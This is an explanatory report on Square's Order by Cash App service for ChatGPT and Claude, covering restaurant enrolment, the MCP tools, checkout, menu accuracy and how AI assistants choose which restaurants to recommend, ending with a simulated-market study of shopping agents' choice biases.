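# Square's ChatGPT app and Claude plugin for ordering from restaurants

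## What Square announced in July 2026

Square is an American company that sells payment terminals and business software to restaurants, shops and other businesses, most of them small. On 1 July 2026 it announced an app for ChatGPT and a plugin for Claude, the AI assistants made by OpenAI and Anthropic. With either one, a person can ask for somewhere to eat, read the menus of nearby restaurants and start an order inside the conversation. Square enrolled eligible US restaurants automatically. For these orders, it charges them no additional marketplace commission, which is the share of an order's value that a delivery app or similar marketplace keeps for bringing in the order.

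### Square, Block and Cash App

Square started in 2009 with a card reader for early smartphones, and has since added tills, online ordering, staff management and loans. Square calls the businesses that take payments through it "sellers". The sellers in this launch are restaurants, cafés and other food and drink businesses.

Square's parent company is Block, led by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. Block also owns Cash App, a phone app people use to send each other money, pay for purchases and take short-term loans. Cash App is the bigger business, with $2.07 billion of gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 compared with Square's $1.16 billion, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Block's results. Square's sellers took $76.4 billion in payments that quarter. Cash App had 60 million active accounts in September, though one person can hold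 several.

Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes the company as being on "both sides of commerce", with millions of sellers on Square and tens of millions of consumers on Cash App. The July launch connects the two sides. The restaurant is a Square customer, and the service that the diner adds to ChatGPT or Claude is called Order by Cash App.

### What a restaurant on Square already runs

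Staff at a Square restaurant record orders and payments on the point of sale (POS), the till software and its hardware. The POS sends each order to a kitchen printer or a kitchen display system (KDS), a screen that shows the cooks what to make. According to Square's *Here for the good stuff*, a page for US restaurants, orders from the delivery apps Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub also appear on the POS, so staff don't need a separate tablet for each app.

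Square Online Ordering is Square's own service for taking orders over the web. The restaurant gets an online ordering profile, a page with its menu, branding, and pickup and delivery options, and shares it with customers through a link or QR code. According to Square's *Boost your business with online ordering*, the profile is available with any Square plan, including the free one, for no separate monthly fee. Cash App runs the checkout, but diners without a Cash App account can pay with a credit or debit card.

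A restaurant needs an online ordering profile to take part in the launch, and having a Square till does not automatically give it one. According to Square's *Set up and manage your online ordering profile*, the account owner has to create the profile by building a menu and then clicking "Enable ordering". Only food and beverage sellers can do so. A café that uses Square only to take cards at the counter therefore has no profile and is not part of the July launch.

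### The announcement

In its press release, Square (2026) said that US food and beverage sellers with an activated Square Online Ordering profile would be the first to go live. Square opted them in, and they had nothing to install or configure. Square sends the sellers' business details, menus, opening hours and ordering information to the AI assistants. It keeps this information in sync with what sellers enter in the Square Dashboard, the web page where they manage their accounts. An order from ChatGPT or Claude goes to the seller's existing online ordering setup, including the POS and the kitchen display.

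Square's product page for the launch, *Show up and sell through AI*, refers to "eligible" businesses with an active profile and lists no further condition for ChatGPT and Claude. It also says that sellers can switch the channel off in the Dashboard, under a heading for AI assistants. Restaurants stay included unless they do this.

Block had already used automatic enrolment in Neighborhoods, its loyalty and rewards programme, which connects Square sellers with Cash App users. After automatic enrolment began, the number of sellers taking part rose more than tenfold. Block reports that over 90% of sellers in the most recent automatically enrolled groups adopted the programme and stayed in it. This is good evidence that automatic enrolment expands a network quickly, but weaker evidence that sellers want to take part, since an owner who never noticed the change would also count as having stayed.

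Square promised restaurants no additional marketplace commission, no new contract and no additional fee on orders placed through AI channels. Restaurants still pay their usual processing fee for card and wallet payments.

Square also said that its reports show where each order came from. This lets an owner count orders from AI assistants separately from those placed through the restaurant's own website.

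The service that diners use seems to be older than the announcement, and they could probably already add it to Claude when Square presented it to restaurants in July. PromptArmor's *Order by Cash App Connector Risk*, a vendor's listing of the Claude version, names Block as that version's author and gives 16 April 2026 as the date it was added. Block's own AI assistant, goose, has an extension that finds restaurants, shows their menus and builds a cart. The setup instructions in goose's *Cash App Extension* point to the same server.

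### "For sellers", but diners install it

Much of the coverage described the products as tools for restaurants. Bacudo (2026) used the headline *Square launches ChatGPT app & Claude plugin for sellers*, and Square's press release focuses on helping sellers reach customers. The description is fair in that the products are meant to benefit restaurants, but it is misleading about the users, who are customers placing orders.

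Diners add Order by Cash App to an AI assistant. Anthropic's *Order by Cash App*, the entry in Claude's directory, invites people to "discover local food spots and order with a conversation". The service gives Claude seven tools, which are functions that an outside service makes available to an AI assistant. All seven are for finding restaurants, showing menus or creating a cart. None reports a restaurant's takings or changes its prices. Restaurant owners can also add the service, and Square suggests doing so to preview how their business appears, but they see what any diner would see.

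Square also runs a server, separate from what it announced on 1 July, that connects AI assistants to a business's own Square account. The server is built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI assistants call tools run by other companies.

Square can enrol a restaurant without any action by the owner, but diners have to add Order by Cash App themselves. If few people nearby have added it, a restaurant can be available in ChatGPT and Claude and receive no orders from either. Neither the press release nor the product page gives the number of diners who have added it.

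### How many restaurants the launch covers

Square wrote that it already helps more than 4.5 million sellers to be found and to trade across search, maps, social media and marketplaces. That figure covers Square's sellers in general, including hairdressers and clothes shops, which the launch left out, so it doesn't measure the size of the launch.

Food On Demand (2026), a trade publication, opened its report of the launch with a figure a tenth of that size, more than 450,000 food and beverage businesses. Square uses the same figure on its page for Canadian restaurants, where it cites its internal data for 2025 and says the figure counts businesses worldwide. The figure is closer to the number eligible, but it counts businesses everywhere, so it still includes restaurants in Canada and other countries outside the launch, as well as American ones that never set up an online ordering profile.

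Square does not appear to have published how many restaurants qualify. Neither the press release nor the product page gives a count. The business highlights in Block's second-quarter letter include figures for the growth of Neighborhoods, but none for restaurants enrolled in ChatGPT and Claude or for orders through them. The eligible restaurants are a subset of Square's food and beverage sellers. The size of that subset depends on what share of those sellers are in the United States and what share of the American ones have switched on online ordering, and Square has given neither figure.

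The number of restaurants available, which Square has not published, matters to diners as well as investors. Someone who asks an AI assistant for lunch wants a choice of nearby places. Even a published national total would not tell diners how many restaurants are near them, since a total of 100,000 might include dozens in one neighbourhood and only one in another.

### Partners Coffee

Square featured one restaurant business by name, Partners Coffee, a speciality coffee company in Brooklyn. According to Square, Partners helped develop and refine the new products by giving feedback on how AI assistants present a seller's information and what customers want to see. Square did not say what the feedback was or what changed as a result.

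Andrew Costaris, digital vice president of Partners, praised the AI tools. Costaris said Partners wants its cafés to be a break from a busy day, without technology getting in the way. With AI tools working in the background, Costaris said, the company is confident that people are discovering it digitally and that it is "consistently growing in efficiency". Digital Commerce 360 and Bacudo both reported the remarks, but neither included sales figures or a second restaurant's view.

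Costaris reported no results, such as the number of orders, a change in revenue or a comparison with the months before, and "efficiency" could refer to almost anything in running a café. Partners also collaborated on the product, and the comments appeared in Square's press release. Partners is not very typical of the businesses Square has in mind, either. Square argues that most small and mid-sized firms lack the engineers or the budget to connect themselves to AI assistants, whereas Partners has an executive whose job is digital business.

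A month later, Square extended the ordering service to Ask Maps, the conversational search in Google Maps. Fast Casual's *Square sellers can get discovered, take orders via Google's Ask Maps AI* (2026) reported another comment from Costaris, that the connection helps Partners show up accurately wherever customers are searching. By then the ChatGPT and Claude versions had been live for five weeks. Square's reports label orders by source, so Partners could presumably have said how many orders had come through them, but the article includes no figure.

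### Agentic commerce, and which businesses come next

Square classes the launch as "agentic commerce", a term for buying in which an AI assistant handles some or all of the steps for a person. Square lists those steps as discovering products, comparing options, starting an order and, "in some cases", checking out for the customer. The term covers anything from asking ChatGPT which local bakery opens earliest, then walking there, to having an assistant buy bread every Saturday without being asked. Order by Cash App falls between these, since the assistant can search and fill a cart but the diner still approves the purchase.

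Square is starting with restaurants and promises on its product page to support retail, services and appointment-based businesses "soon", without giving a date. The August extension to Google Maps gave customers another app to order through but did not add other types of seller.

EMARKETER's *Square boosts food and beverage sellers through ChatGPT and Claude discoverability* gives a likely reason Square started with food. To sell a shop's goods, an AI assistant needs information about what is in stock, and many retailers, especially small ones, keep that information in separate systems that do not connect. Restaurants avoid much of this difficulty because their menus are short and change slowly, and they make most dishes to order, so there is less stock to track. If EMARKETER is right, how easily Square enrolled restaurants is a poor guide to how soon it can enroll a hardware shop.

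For the restaurants already enrolled, the announcement contains four claims that an owner could check:

- A diner can place an order in a chat. The press release has customers "place orders" through the AI assistants, while the product page more cautiously has them "start an order", which they may have to finish on the restaurant's own ordering page.
- AI assistants will find the restaurant. Square supplies the menu and the opening hours, but accurate details do not guarantee that ChatGPT or Claude will suggest the place to someone who has not named it.
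- The order costs no extra marketplace commission. That is a statement about one charge among the several that an online order can carry.
- One connection to Square reaches many AI assistants. Two were live on the day of the announcement, and Square said that it was working with Amazon on a third, Alexa+.

Even if all four hold, the channel could still bring in little business. EMARKETER expects large sales through AI platforms by the end of the decade, but it wrote in the same analysis that agentic commerce "has yet to gain traction".

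## How an order travels from the chat to the kitchen

A diner who has added Order by Cash App to Claude can ask for a coffee and a pastry to pick up nearby. Claude can find cafés, show their menus and put a latte and a croissant in a cart within the conversation. The diner then most likely pays on a web page, whether they order through Claude or ChatGPT. After that, the café handles the order like any other online order.

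Square has described in some detail what happens at the café. Less is publicly known about what happens inside the chat, and for some steps the only public evidence is the name of a tool.

### Apps, plugins and connectors

Square announced a "ChatGPT app" and a "Claude plugin", but OpenAI and Anthropic now use these words a little differently. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, an app links ChatGPT to an outside service such as Google Drive or Slack, so that ChatGPT can look things up or take actions there. A plugin is a package that people install, and it can contain apps, "skills" (reusable instructions for a type of task) or both. On *Agentic Commerce*, the product page for the launch, Square mixes the terms by telling restaurant owners to add the Order by Cash App "plugin" from the ChatGPT "app store".

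Anthropic calls a link between Claude and an outside service a "connector", and it lists Order by Cash App as one. Its connector directory contains MCP servers that it has reviewed, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*. Anthropic's plugins are a separate kind of add-on that can use connectors. In the companies' current terms, Square launched a ChatGPT plugin and a Claude connector.

Once a diner has installed a plugin, ChatGPT uses it automatically whenever it is relevant to a request, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. The diner can also select it by typing @ and its name. Some plugins require users to sign in to the outside service, but the setup guide for goose, an AI assistant that Block created, has no sign-in step for the ordering service, so diners can probably browse menus without a Cash App account.

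### How Claude reaches Block's server

To show a café's current menu, Claude has to request it from Block's server while the diner waits. MCP gives the two a common format for the request and the reply. In the coffee order, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. Claude connects to the server and gets a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a description of what it does and a specification of the information it needs.
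2. The diner asks for coffee. Claude picks a tool whose description fits and calls it, filling in details such as the place and the kind of food.
3. The server runs the search and returns the results as text.
4. Claude reads the text, then writes a reply or calls another tool.

OpenAI built ChatGPT's apps on the same protocol, as it explained in OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*.

Ordering food by text alone is awkward because a latte might come in three sizes with four kinds of milk, and most people would rather tap the options than type them. In January, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026) introduced an extension of the same name that lets the server supply a small web page, which the assistant displays inside the chat. When the diner presses a button, the page sends a request to the assistant, which calls the matching tool on the server.

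The page runs in a sandbox, so it cannot read the rest of the chat window or the browser's cookies. In Claude, it can appear as a card in the conversation, in a side panel or full screen, according to Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude*. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* explains that if an assistant cannot display the page, the tools still work and return text. PromptArmor lists Order by Cash App as an MCP App, which is consistent with the Claude entry's mention of an interactive ordering view.

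### The seven tools

Anthropic's entry lists the seven tools by name only, and goose's guide to the same server describes several functions without naming the tools. Even the best-supported rows below therefore depend on matching a description to a name.

| Tool | Likely use in the coffee order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| discover-nearby-restaurants | Finds cafés near the diner | goose describes this search and gives an example |
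| get-multiple-menus | Fetches several cafés' menus for comparison | The name, and a mention of comparing menus by Anthropic |
| get-single-menu | Fetches one café's menu as text | goose gives an example |
| get-single-menu-view | Displays one menu as a page in the chat | The name only |
| get-restaurant-ordering-view | Opens a page in the chat for choosing and customising items | The name, and a mention of an ordering view by Anthropic |
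| create-cart | Puts the latte and croissant in a cart | goose describes this step |
| app_create-cart | Creates the cart when the diner presses a button on the page | The name, and the way MCP Apps usually work |

### Finding a café

In goose's example, someone asks for quick, healthy food from restaurants that are open now near 375 W Broadway in New York. The search returns four places with their addresses, opening hours and a short description of the food. goose then recommends two and offers to show either menu. The search can also filter by cuisine or brand name. A request for coffee would presumably work the same way.

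ChatGPT can give an app the diner's approximate location, which it works out from their device's IP address. This identifies a city or region, not a street, so it is hard for the app to tell which restaurants are nearby. The right city may be close enough for someone looking for houses, which is OpenAI's example, but someone who wants a coffee on the way to work needs a café within a few blocks.

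OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* tell developers not to request GPS coordinates or addresses, but diners can still type in where they are. Several of goose's examples include phrases such as "near Union Square". OpenAI does not explain how its rule applies to an address that the diner volunteers. "Coffee and a croissant near Union Square" is probably a much better request than "coffee and a croissant nearby".

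ChatGPT may pass on more than the location. OpenAI says an app can use relevant context from the conversation and from ChatGPT's memory, if the diner has switched memory on. An earlier remark about avoiding dairy could affect the coffee order. OpenAI requires developers to collect only what a task needs. Anthropic has a similar rule and also forbids software in its directory from extracting data from Claude's memory or chat history.

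### Choosing the coffee and the pastry

After picking a café, the diner can read its menu in two forms. The text version lists categories, prices, descriptions and recommended items. Claude can answer follow-up questions from this text, such as which pastries cost less than $5, without contacting the server again. According to goose's guide, menus can also include calories and allergens.

In an interactive view, the diner sees the menu as a page and taps the items. The two tools with "view" in their names probably produce these pages, but it is unclear why there are two. Perhaps one only displays a menu and the other lets the diner order from it.

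Whether the menu appears as an interactive page or as text from Claude affects accuracy. The server can send data straight to the interactive page, so prices there need not pass through the AI model. When Claude writes out a menu or answers a question about it, the model has to read and restate the text, and it can make a mistake. The diner can catch a wrong price at checkout, but the checkout page may not reveal a wrong answer about nuts, which is more serious. goose's guide suggests "Order a nut-free lunch" as a prompt, but a diner with an allergy would do better to ask the café.

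According to goose's guide, the assistant then fills the cart with items, their quantities and their "modifiers", which are options such as oat milk or an extra shot. There are two tools for this, create-cart and app_create-cart. MCP Apps lets developers create tools that the interactive page can call but that are hidden from the model, which is useful for buttons and forms. The prefix in app_create-cart suggests that it is one of these. If so, the model would call create-cart when a diner types "add a latte", and the page would call app_create-cart when the diner taps a button.

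The assistant may ask for permission before it creates the cart. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT can fetch information without asking but asks before making changes, so it would search for cafés and open menus on its own, then perhaps ask the user to confirm the cart.

Claude's confirmation prompts depend partly on how developers label their tools and partly on the user's settings. According to Anthropic, a tool that only reads information can run without a separate confirmation each time, while one that changes or deletes data can require it. PromptArmor lists the connector as having read and write permissions, but neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic's entry shows how Block labelled the individual tools.

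### Where the diner pays

At this point the diner has chosen a latte and a croissant but has not been charged. Square says that, depending on the AI assistant, diners either complete the purchase inside it or go to the seller's online ordering page, where the items are already in the cart. Square does not say which happens in ChatGPT or in Claude.

The sources conflict on whether diners can pay inside Claude. According to the directory entry for Order by Cash App, they can "check out, all in the conversation". But Anthropic's help page on interactive connectors says that they can't make purchases and that purchases through in-chat views "aren't supported". None of the seven tools has a name that suggests payment. goose's guide ends with a checkout link that the diner follows to pay through Cash App.

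Anthropic's directory policy supports the same conclusion, since it excludes software that carries out financial transactions for users unless Anthropic has given written permission. This is weaker evidence because Block could have obtained permission, and the directory also includes a connector for Square sellers whose entry lists the ability to "process payments".

In the directory entry, "check out" probably means reaching a checkout link. Claude may ask the diner to confirm before opening the link, because it skips that prompt only for web addresses the developer has declared in advance. Some connectors can open a website inside Claude, next to the conversation. If Order by Cash App does this, the diner could pay on the web page without leaving Claude, and the entry would be nearly accurate. This remains a guess, because Anthropic's help page does not list Order by Cash App among its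 examples.

ChatGPT has three possible routes, which OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* sets out for developers:

- With external checkout, a button takes the diner out of ChatGPT to the developer's own website or app, where they pay.
- With saved payment methods, the diner picks a card that they have already stored with the merchant and confirms the purchase in ChatGPT. The merchant's server then charges the card.
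- With the ChatGPT payment sheet, the diner can enter a new card or use a service such as Apple Pay without leaving the chat. OpenAI offers this only to selected marketplaces, in a private test.

Order by Cash App most likely uses external checkout. OpenAI recommends it for most developers and, in its plugin guidelines, calls it "the required approach" for those outside the test. Square's launch announcement does not mention the test. The payment sheet also needs a tool named complete_checkout, which the Claude version lacks, although the ChatGPT version could have different tools.

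Saved payment methods are harder to rule out. They would suit Cash App, which already holds many people's payment details, and would let a signed-in diner buy the coffee without leaving ChatGPT. This would require a tool that charges the diner, and there is no public sign of one. Larger chains also keep payment in their own apps or sites. Starbucks customers who pick a drink in ChatGPT pay in the Starbucks app or on its website, according to PYMNTS's *Welcome to Vibe Ordering, ChatGPT Is Taking Your Order Now*.

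In goose's guide, the diner pays "through Cash App", while Square refers to the seller's ordering page. These may well be the same page, because Cash App runs the checkout for Square Online Ordering.

Google's Ask Maps also uses Order by Cash App. Square says it treats payments there as standard online purchases, according to Digital Transactions' *Square, Toast Jump into AI-Boosted Google Maps* (2026). Diners can use a credit or debit card, Apple Pay, Google Pay, a Cash App balance or a gift card, and can redeem coupons. If they have logged in to Cash App, Square uses their stored card. Otherwise, they can type in their card details. The checkout for ChatGPT and Claude orders probably offers much the same choices, but Square has not confirmed this.

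On the available evidence, Square's claim that a diner can place an order in a chat is true for choosing the food and filling the cart, but the diner will probably have to open a web page to pay. This extra step lets the diner check the café, the items and the total before paying.

### From payment to the kitchen

Once the diner has paid, an order for a latte and a croissant appears with the other online orders on the POS or the kitchen display, and the barista prepares it as usual. A label in the Dashboard and on the POS shows where the order came from.

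Square says the order enters the café's systems after the diner places it, so a cart abandoned at checkout presumably never reaches the café. Square has not explained how the label follows the diner from the chat to the web page, but the checkout link probably carries it. If so, someone who reads the menu in Claude and later goes to the café's website on their own would count as an ordinary website customer.

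### Out-of-date menus and sold-out croissants

The menu a diner sees in the chat comes from the café's Square catalogue, which lists its items, prices, options and availability. Square passes changes on in real time, so the café has no separate menu to update for ChatGPT or Claude. Square (2026) described a similar arrangement for Google Maps in August.

Square's live catalogue is an advantage over a menu that an AI assistant finds on an old web page. Square promises that customers "always see what's actually in stock", but it can't guarantee this because the catalogue contains only what the café has recorded. If the croissants are gone and nobody has updated Square, the catalogue will still list them. Similarly, if a café closes early because someone is ill and doesn't change its hours, Square will still show it as open.

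The catalogue can also change during the conversation. Suppose Claude fetches the menu at 8:40, when the café has one almond croissant left. A customer at the counter buys it at 8:45, and the café's stock record changes immediately. At 8:50 the diner asks Claude which pastries have almonds. If Claude answers from the text it already has, it will recommend the sold-out croissant. goose's guide presents reusing the text as a convenience, and usually it is one, but the text doesn't include stock changes made since the last request to the server.

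Square has not documented when it checks stock for these orders. If it checks when creating the cart, the tool can return an error when a pastry is sold out, and Claude can suggest a different one. OpenAI and Anthropic both require developers to handle errors with clear messages. If Square first checks at checkout, the diner doesn't find out until then that the item is sold out. If the café sells its last croissant at the counter after the diner has paid for it online, the staff have to offer a replacement or return the money.

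### Refunds and cancellations

Square's FAQ on AI ordering does not cover refunds. Square says it processes these orders like any other online order, so a refund presumably comes from the café through Square's normal system. For external checkout in ChatGPT, OpenAI says that refunds, payment, billing and taxes are all handled on the developer's side.

Claude probably can't help much if the latte never arrives. None of the seven tools appears, from its name, to cancel an order, request a refund or check whether the food is ready. The diner would have to use whatever contact details or order updates the checkout page provides, or speak to someone at the counter. OpenAI and Anthropic require developers to give users a way to get help, so a diner should also be able to contact Block.

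A reply in the chat isn't proof that an order went through. For plugins that handle financial trades, OpenAI warns that a ChatGPT message alone does not show that the transaction went through, and that people should check the provider's receipt. The same advice makes sense for restaurant orders, because someone in a hurry could easily mistake "your order is ready for checkout" for a confirmation.

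### What Anthropic checks

Below the list of tools, Anthropic advises people to add connectors only from developers they trust. It says it does not control which tools developers offer and "cannot verify that they will work as intended or that they won't change". This standard warning also appears on the entry for Square's seller connector, so it doesn't indicate a particular problem with Order by Cash App.

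The warning follows from how MCP works. The tools run on Block's computers, so Block can change what create-cart does at any time without the diner installing anything. Anthropic can inspect a connector when the developer submits it and check it again later, but it does not run the code.

Anthropic automatically scans each new connector for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it under the label "Community". If a connector seems especially useful, Anthropic may then select it for a slower review in which people test each tool, and it can earn the label "Verified". The tools run the same way under either label.

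Block is a large payments company with a reputation to protect, so a malicious change seems unlikely. An ordinary fault, such as an update that drops the oat milk from the cart, seems more likely. The diner can catch this kind of error at checkout if the page shows the options and the diner reads it.

### The tools that sellers use

The café's owner can also connect Claude to Square, but through a different, easily confused connector. Anthropic's directory entry, *Square*, describes a connector for viewing transactions, managing customer profiles, tracking stock, processing payments and producing financial reports. An owner could use it to find out how many croissants the café sold last week, but it has no use for a diner looking for coffee.

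*Square MCP Server*, an entry in a third-party directory, describes this connector's three tools. The assistant uses get_service_info to find out what operations Square offers in an area such as payments or the catalogue, then get_type_info to look up the details an operation requires, and then make_api_request to carry it out, whether that means listing stock or creating an order. Square's documentation explains that the owner can log in with a Square account. This login gives the assistant access to private business data that Order by Cash App's diners never see.

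The last of these tools, make_api_request, is far more general than anything in Order by Cash App. Anthropic rejects catch-all tools that can both read and change data, according to its current checklist for developers, and make_api_request looks a lot like one. Square's connector may predate the rule, or Anthropic may have made an exception. The owner has more reason than the diner to pay attention to permission prompts, since a mistake could affect the whole business.

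On 12 November 2026, Square announced an improved version of Square MCP, its server for sellers' accounts. In the same release, it introduced Square CLI, which lets sellers and developers work with Square through typed commands, and made Squaremates generally available to sellers in the United States. Squaremates is an AI agent inside the Square Dashboard and is now the main thing sellers see when they sign in. Square developed it from Managerbot, which had opened for public testing six months earlier.

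Squaremates can find customers who have stopped coming and draft a discount to bring them back, or compare labour costs with sales and propose a staff schedule. A feature still being tested checks which supplies are running low and fills a cart on a supplier's website, leaving the owner to complete the order. This is close to what Order by Cash App does for a diner.

Squaremates can edit prices, descriptions and images in bulk in the café's catalogue, and can change which sales channels an item appears in. Order by Cash App uses the same catalogue in both ChatGPT and Claude, so an owner who approves a batch of changes without reading them closely could show diners a wrong price in both assistants.

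## What it means for a restaurant to be found by an AI assistant

Before a café can receive an order through ChatGPT or Claude, the diner has to choose it. Square's marketing suggests that it handles this too, telling restaurants that when customers ask an AI assistant where to eat nearby, "your Square listings put your business in the recommendation". Lower on the same page, Square promises only that a seller who keeps its account current is "indexable". This means an assistant can read the café's details, but it may still not recommend the café.

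### Four conditions

A restaurant has to meet four conditions to get an order through Order by Cash App from someone who didn't already have that restaurant in mind.

| Condition | What has to happen | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable data | The current menu, opening hours and address reach the assistant | Square, if the seller keeps them up to date |
| The ordering service | The assistant calls Order by Cash App | The diner, who adds it, and OpenAI or Anthropic |
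| The search results | Block's server includes the restaurant in its reply | Block, along with the diner's location and wording |
| The recommendation | The assistant names the restaurant to the diner | The AI model and the diner's preferences |

Square can give every eligible seller readable data. Its parent company, Block, runs the server, so Square also has some control over the search results, but it can't promise every seller a place in them. In the example in goose's guide, a search in Manhattan returned four restaurants, which must have left out many others. Block has not published how the server chooses or ranks results.

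Suppose people near a café ask ChatGPT for coffee 1,000 times in a month. Diners who have added Order by Cash App make 50 of those requests, and ChatGPT calls the service for 40 of them. The café appears in the results 20 times, and ChatGPT recommends it 5 times. These numbers are invented, but they show where the café could lose potential orders. Improving the menu in Square would have no effect on the 950 requests from people who haven't added the app.

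### When ChatGPT uses or suggests the service

ChatGPT determines whether an installed plugin is relevant to a request largely from text written by the developer. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* advises developers to test this text with "indirect" prompts, in which people describe what they want without naming the product. Block writes the text for Order by Cash App, so a restaurant owner can't improve it.

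In its developer documentation, *Plugins*, OpenAI forbids developers such as Block from writing descriptions that try to make the model prefer one plugin over another. It also tells them to keep words such as "best" and "pick_me" out of tool names.

An app can fail to appear even when its description matches the user's request. In *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that an app opened when the developer typed its name but rarely in response to a request such as "I want to book a trip", which its description covered. This is one developer's experience, but a diner who types "get me some lunch" could have the same problem.

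Diners who haven't installed Order by Cash App depend on ChatGPT to suggest it. When OpenAI launched apps in October 2025, it said that ChatGPT could do this, and gave the example of offering the property app Zillow to someone talking about buying a home. An older guide for developers, OpenAI's *User Interaction*, lists what the model takes into account:

- the conversation so far, including memories and any stated preference for a tool
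- whether the user asked for the brand, or the brand turned up in search results
- the names and descriptions of the app's tools
- whether the user has already connected the app

If no connected tool clearly matches the request, ChatGPT uses its built-in abilities instead. For a question about restaurants, that usually means a web search.

It is hard to tell how often ChatGPT makes these suggestions. OpenAI mentions them on its help page on plugins. Alpic, a software vendor, quoted a changelog entry from 9 July 2026 that said ChatGPT could recommend and install plugins in some conversations, but Alpic had not yet seen the feature work. In another forum thread, *In Chat Recommendation of MCP Apps*, a member who appears to work at OpenAI said the company runs many experiments on recommendations and has a strong incentive not to share much about the algorithm, because people would try to game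 it.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, plugins with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may qualify for proactive suggestions. This is awkward for a new service, which would like suggestions to attract users but needs users before it can qualify. OpenAI hasn't said whether Order by Cash App qualifies.

### When Claude suggests it

Anthropic is more open about its rules for suggesting connectors. Claude can suggest any connector in the directory, including one the user has never added. If someone asks for a weekend hiking trail, for example, Claude can suggest a trail-finding app without the user naming one.

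Shopping connectors are an exception, because Claude suggests one only if the user names it. Anthropic does not say whether ordering a meal counts as shopping. If it does, Claude's suggestions won't introduce Order by Cash App to diners who haven't heard of it.

When a user asks for restaurant booking, music or rides, Anthropic lets Claude show the connectors that fit the request and wait for the user to pick one, even if the user has already connected one of them. Food ordering could fall under the same rule. Claude can skip the question if the user names a connector or has used it for that kind of request before. A diner's first order may therefore matter a good deal, since Claude could go straight to the same service the next time.

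Who sees a suggestion also depends on the directory's ranking and the user's plan. Anthropic ranks the directory by usage, which favours established connectors. On Team and Enterprise plans, Claude suggests only connectors that the organisation has added, so someone using a work account to order lunch probably won't be shown Order by Cash App unless an administrator has added it.

### "Where should I eat?"

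A diner in San Francisco who has not added the service might ask ChatGPT for good restaurants nearby. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may rewrite the question as "top restaurants San Francisco" and send it to a search provider. If ChatGPT remembers that the diner is vegan, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" instead.

Searches like these favour places that people have written about, so a restaurant with years of reviews and a few newspaper articles has an advantage over a new café whose only complete record is its Square menu. OpenAI says it ranks results on several factors and does not guarantee placement. To be eligible, a restaurant's website has to let OpenAI's search crawler read it, which is separate from anything in the Square Dashboard.

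ChatGPT's own search may also have a more precise location for the diner. If people choose to share their device's location, ChatGPT can use it to answer questions about nearby businesses. Plugins are supposed to rely on a coarse location, so the built-in search might find the café on the corner while Order by Cash App searches the whole city.

In July 2026 ChatGPT gained a large new source of opinions about restaurants. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) reported that Yelp, the American review site, had licensed its reviews, ratings and photos to OpenAI for use in answers. Square does not control this material. It lists a seller's hours, menu, inventory, location and ordering profile as the details AI assistants can read, and none of these show how good the food or drink is.

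Yelp followed this in August with table booking and waitlists inside ChatGPT, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. OpenAI's help page lists OpenTable, Resy and Yelp as sources of available tables and doesn't mention Square.

Reservations have another advantage. OpenAI's *Restaurant reservation conversion spec* describes a "Reserve" button on the card that ChatGPT shows for a restaurant. The button opens the booking company's plugin directly, so the diner doesn't have to think of the plugin first. OpenAI matches the booking company's list of businesses to the restaurants in its answers by name and address, with phone numbers and web addresses as further clues. The feature is in beta and open only to approved partners.

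An "Order" button of the same kind would remove Square's biggest obstacle, because ChatGPT could recommend a café from a web search and then offer to start the order. OpenAI's index of developer documents lists similar arrangements for product checkout and quotes from local services, but none for food orders.

### Asking for a restaurant by name

A regular who types "order my usual latte from Partners Coffee" has already chosen the café, so the assistant only has to call the service and find the right business. Square's data is most useful in this case, because the diner wants to know whether the café is open and what is on the menu, and the catalogue should include both.

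This is also the case Square invites owners to test. To preview a business in ChatGPT, Square tells owners to add Order by Cash App, ask to order from the business and use the plugin. An owner who does this names both the café and the service. If the café appears, the owner learns that its data is readable but learns almost nothing about whether someone who doesn't know the café would find it.

A more informative test would be to start a new conversation and ask for coffee near a particular crossroads, without naming a restaurant or app. Someone else could get a different result, since ChatGPT uses memory and past conversations. The apparent OpenAI employee on the forum advised app developers to test with friends and colleagues who use ChatGPT in different ways.

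### Two similar cafés on one street

Suppose two cafés on the same block both use Square, sell similar coffee at similar prices, and appear in the same search results. The assistant has to decide whether to mention both and which to mention first. Researchers have studied choices like this by giving AI agents money to spend in simulated markets.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which one AI agent shops for each customer and another represents each business. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. The restaurants serve Mexican food, and a second set of businesses consists of contractors.

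Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The researchers score a purchase with the formula

*utility = value × fit − price*

Fit is 1 if the restaurant supplies every dish and amenity the customer wants, and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the dishes, so food that costs $15 on average has a value of $30. Buying it for $14 at a restaurant with the right amenities scores 16. Buying it for $12 at a restaurant without them scores −12, because the customer has paid for a meal that doesn't meet the request.

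The researchers tested whether list order affects an agent's choice by giving agents three identical businesses and changing only their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the restaurant listed third 57.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 compared offers most when hiring contractors, but even then it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The agents mostly settled for the first acceptable offer, so a restaurant gained more from replying quickly than from having better food or lower prices.

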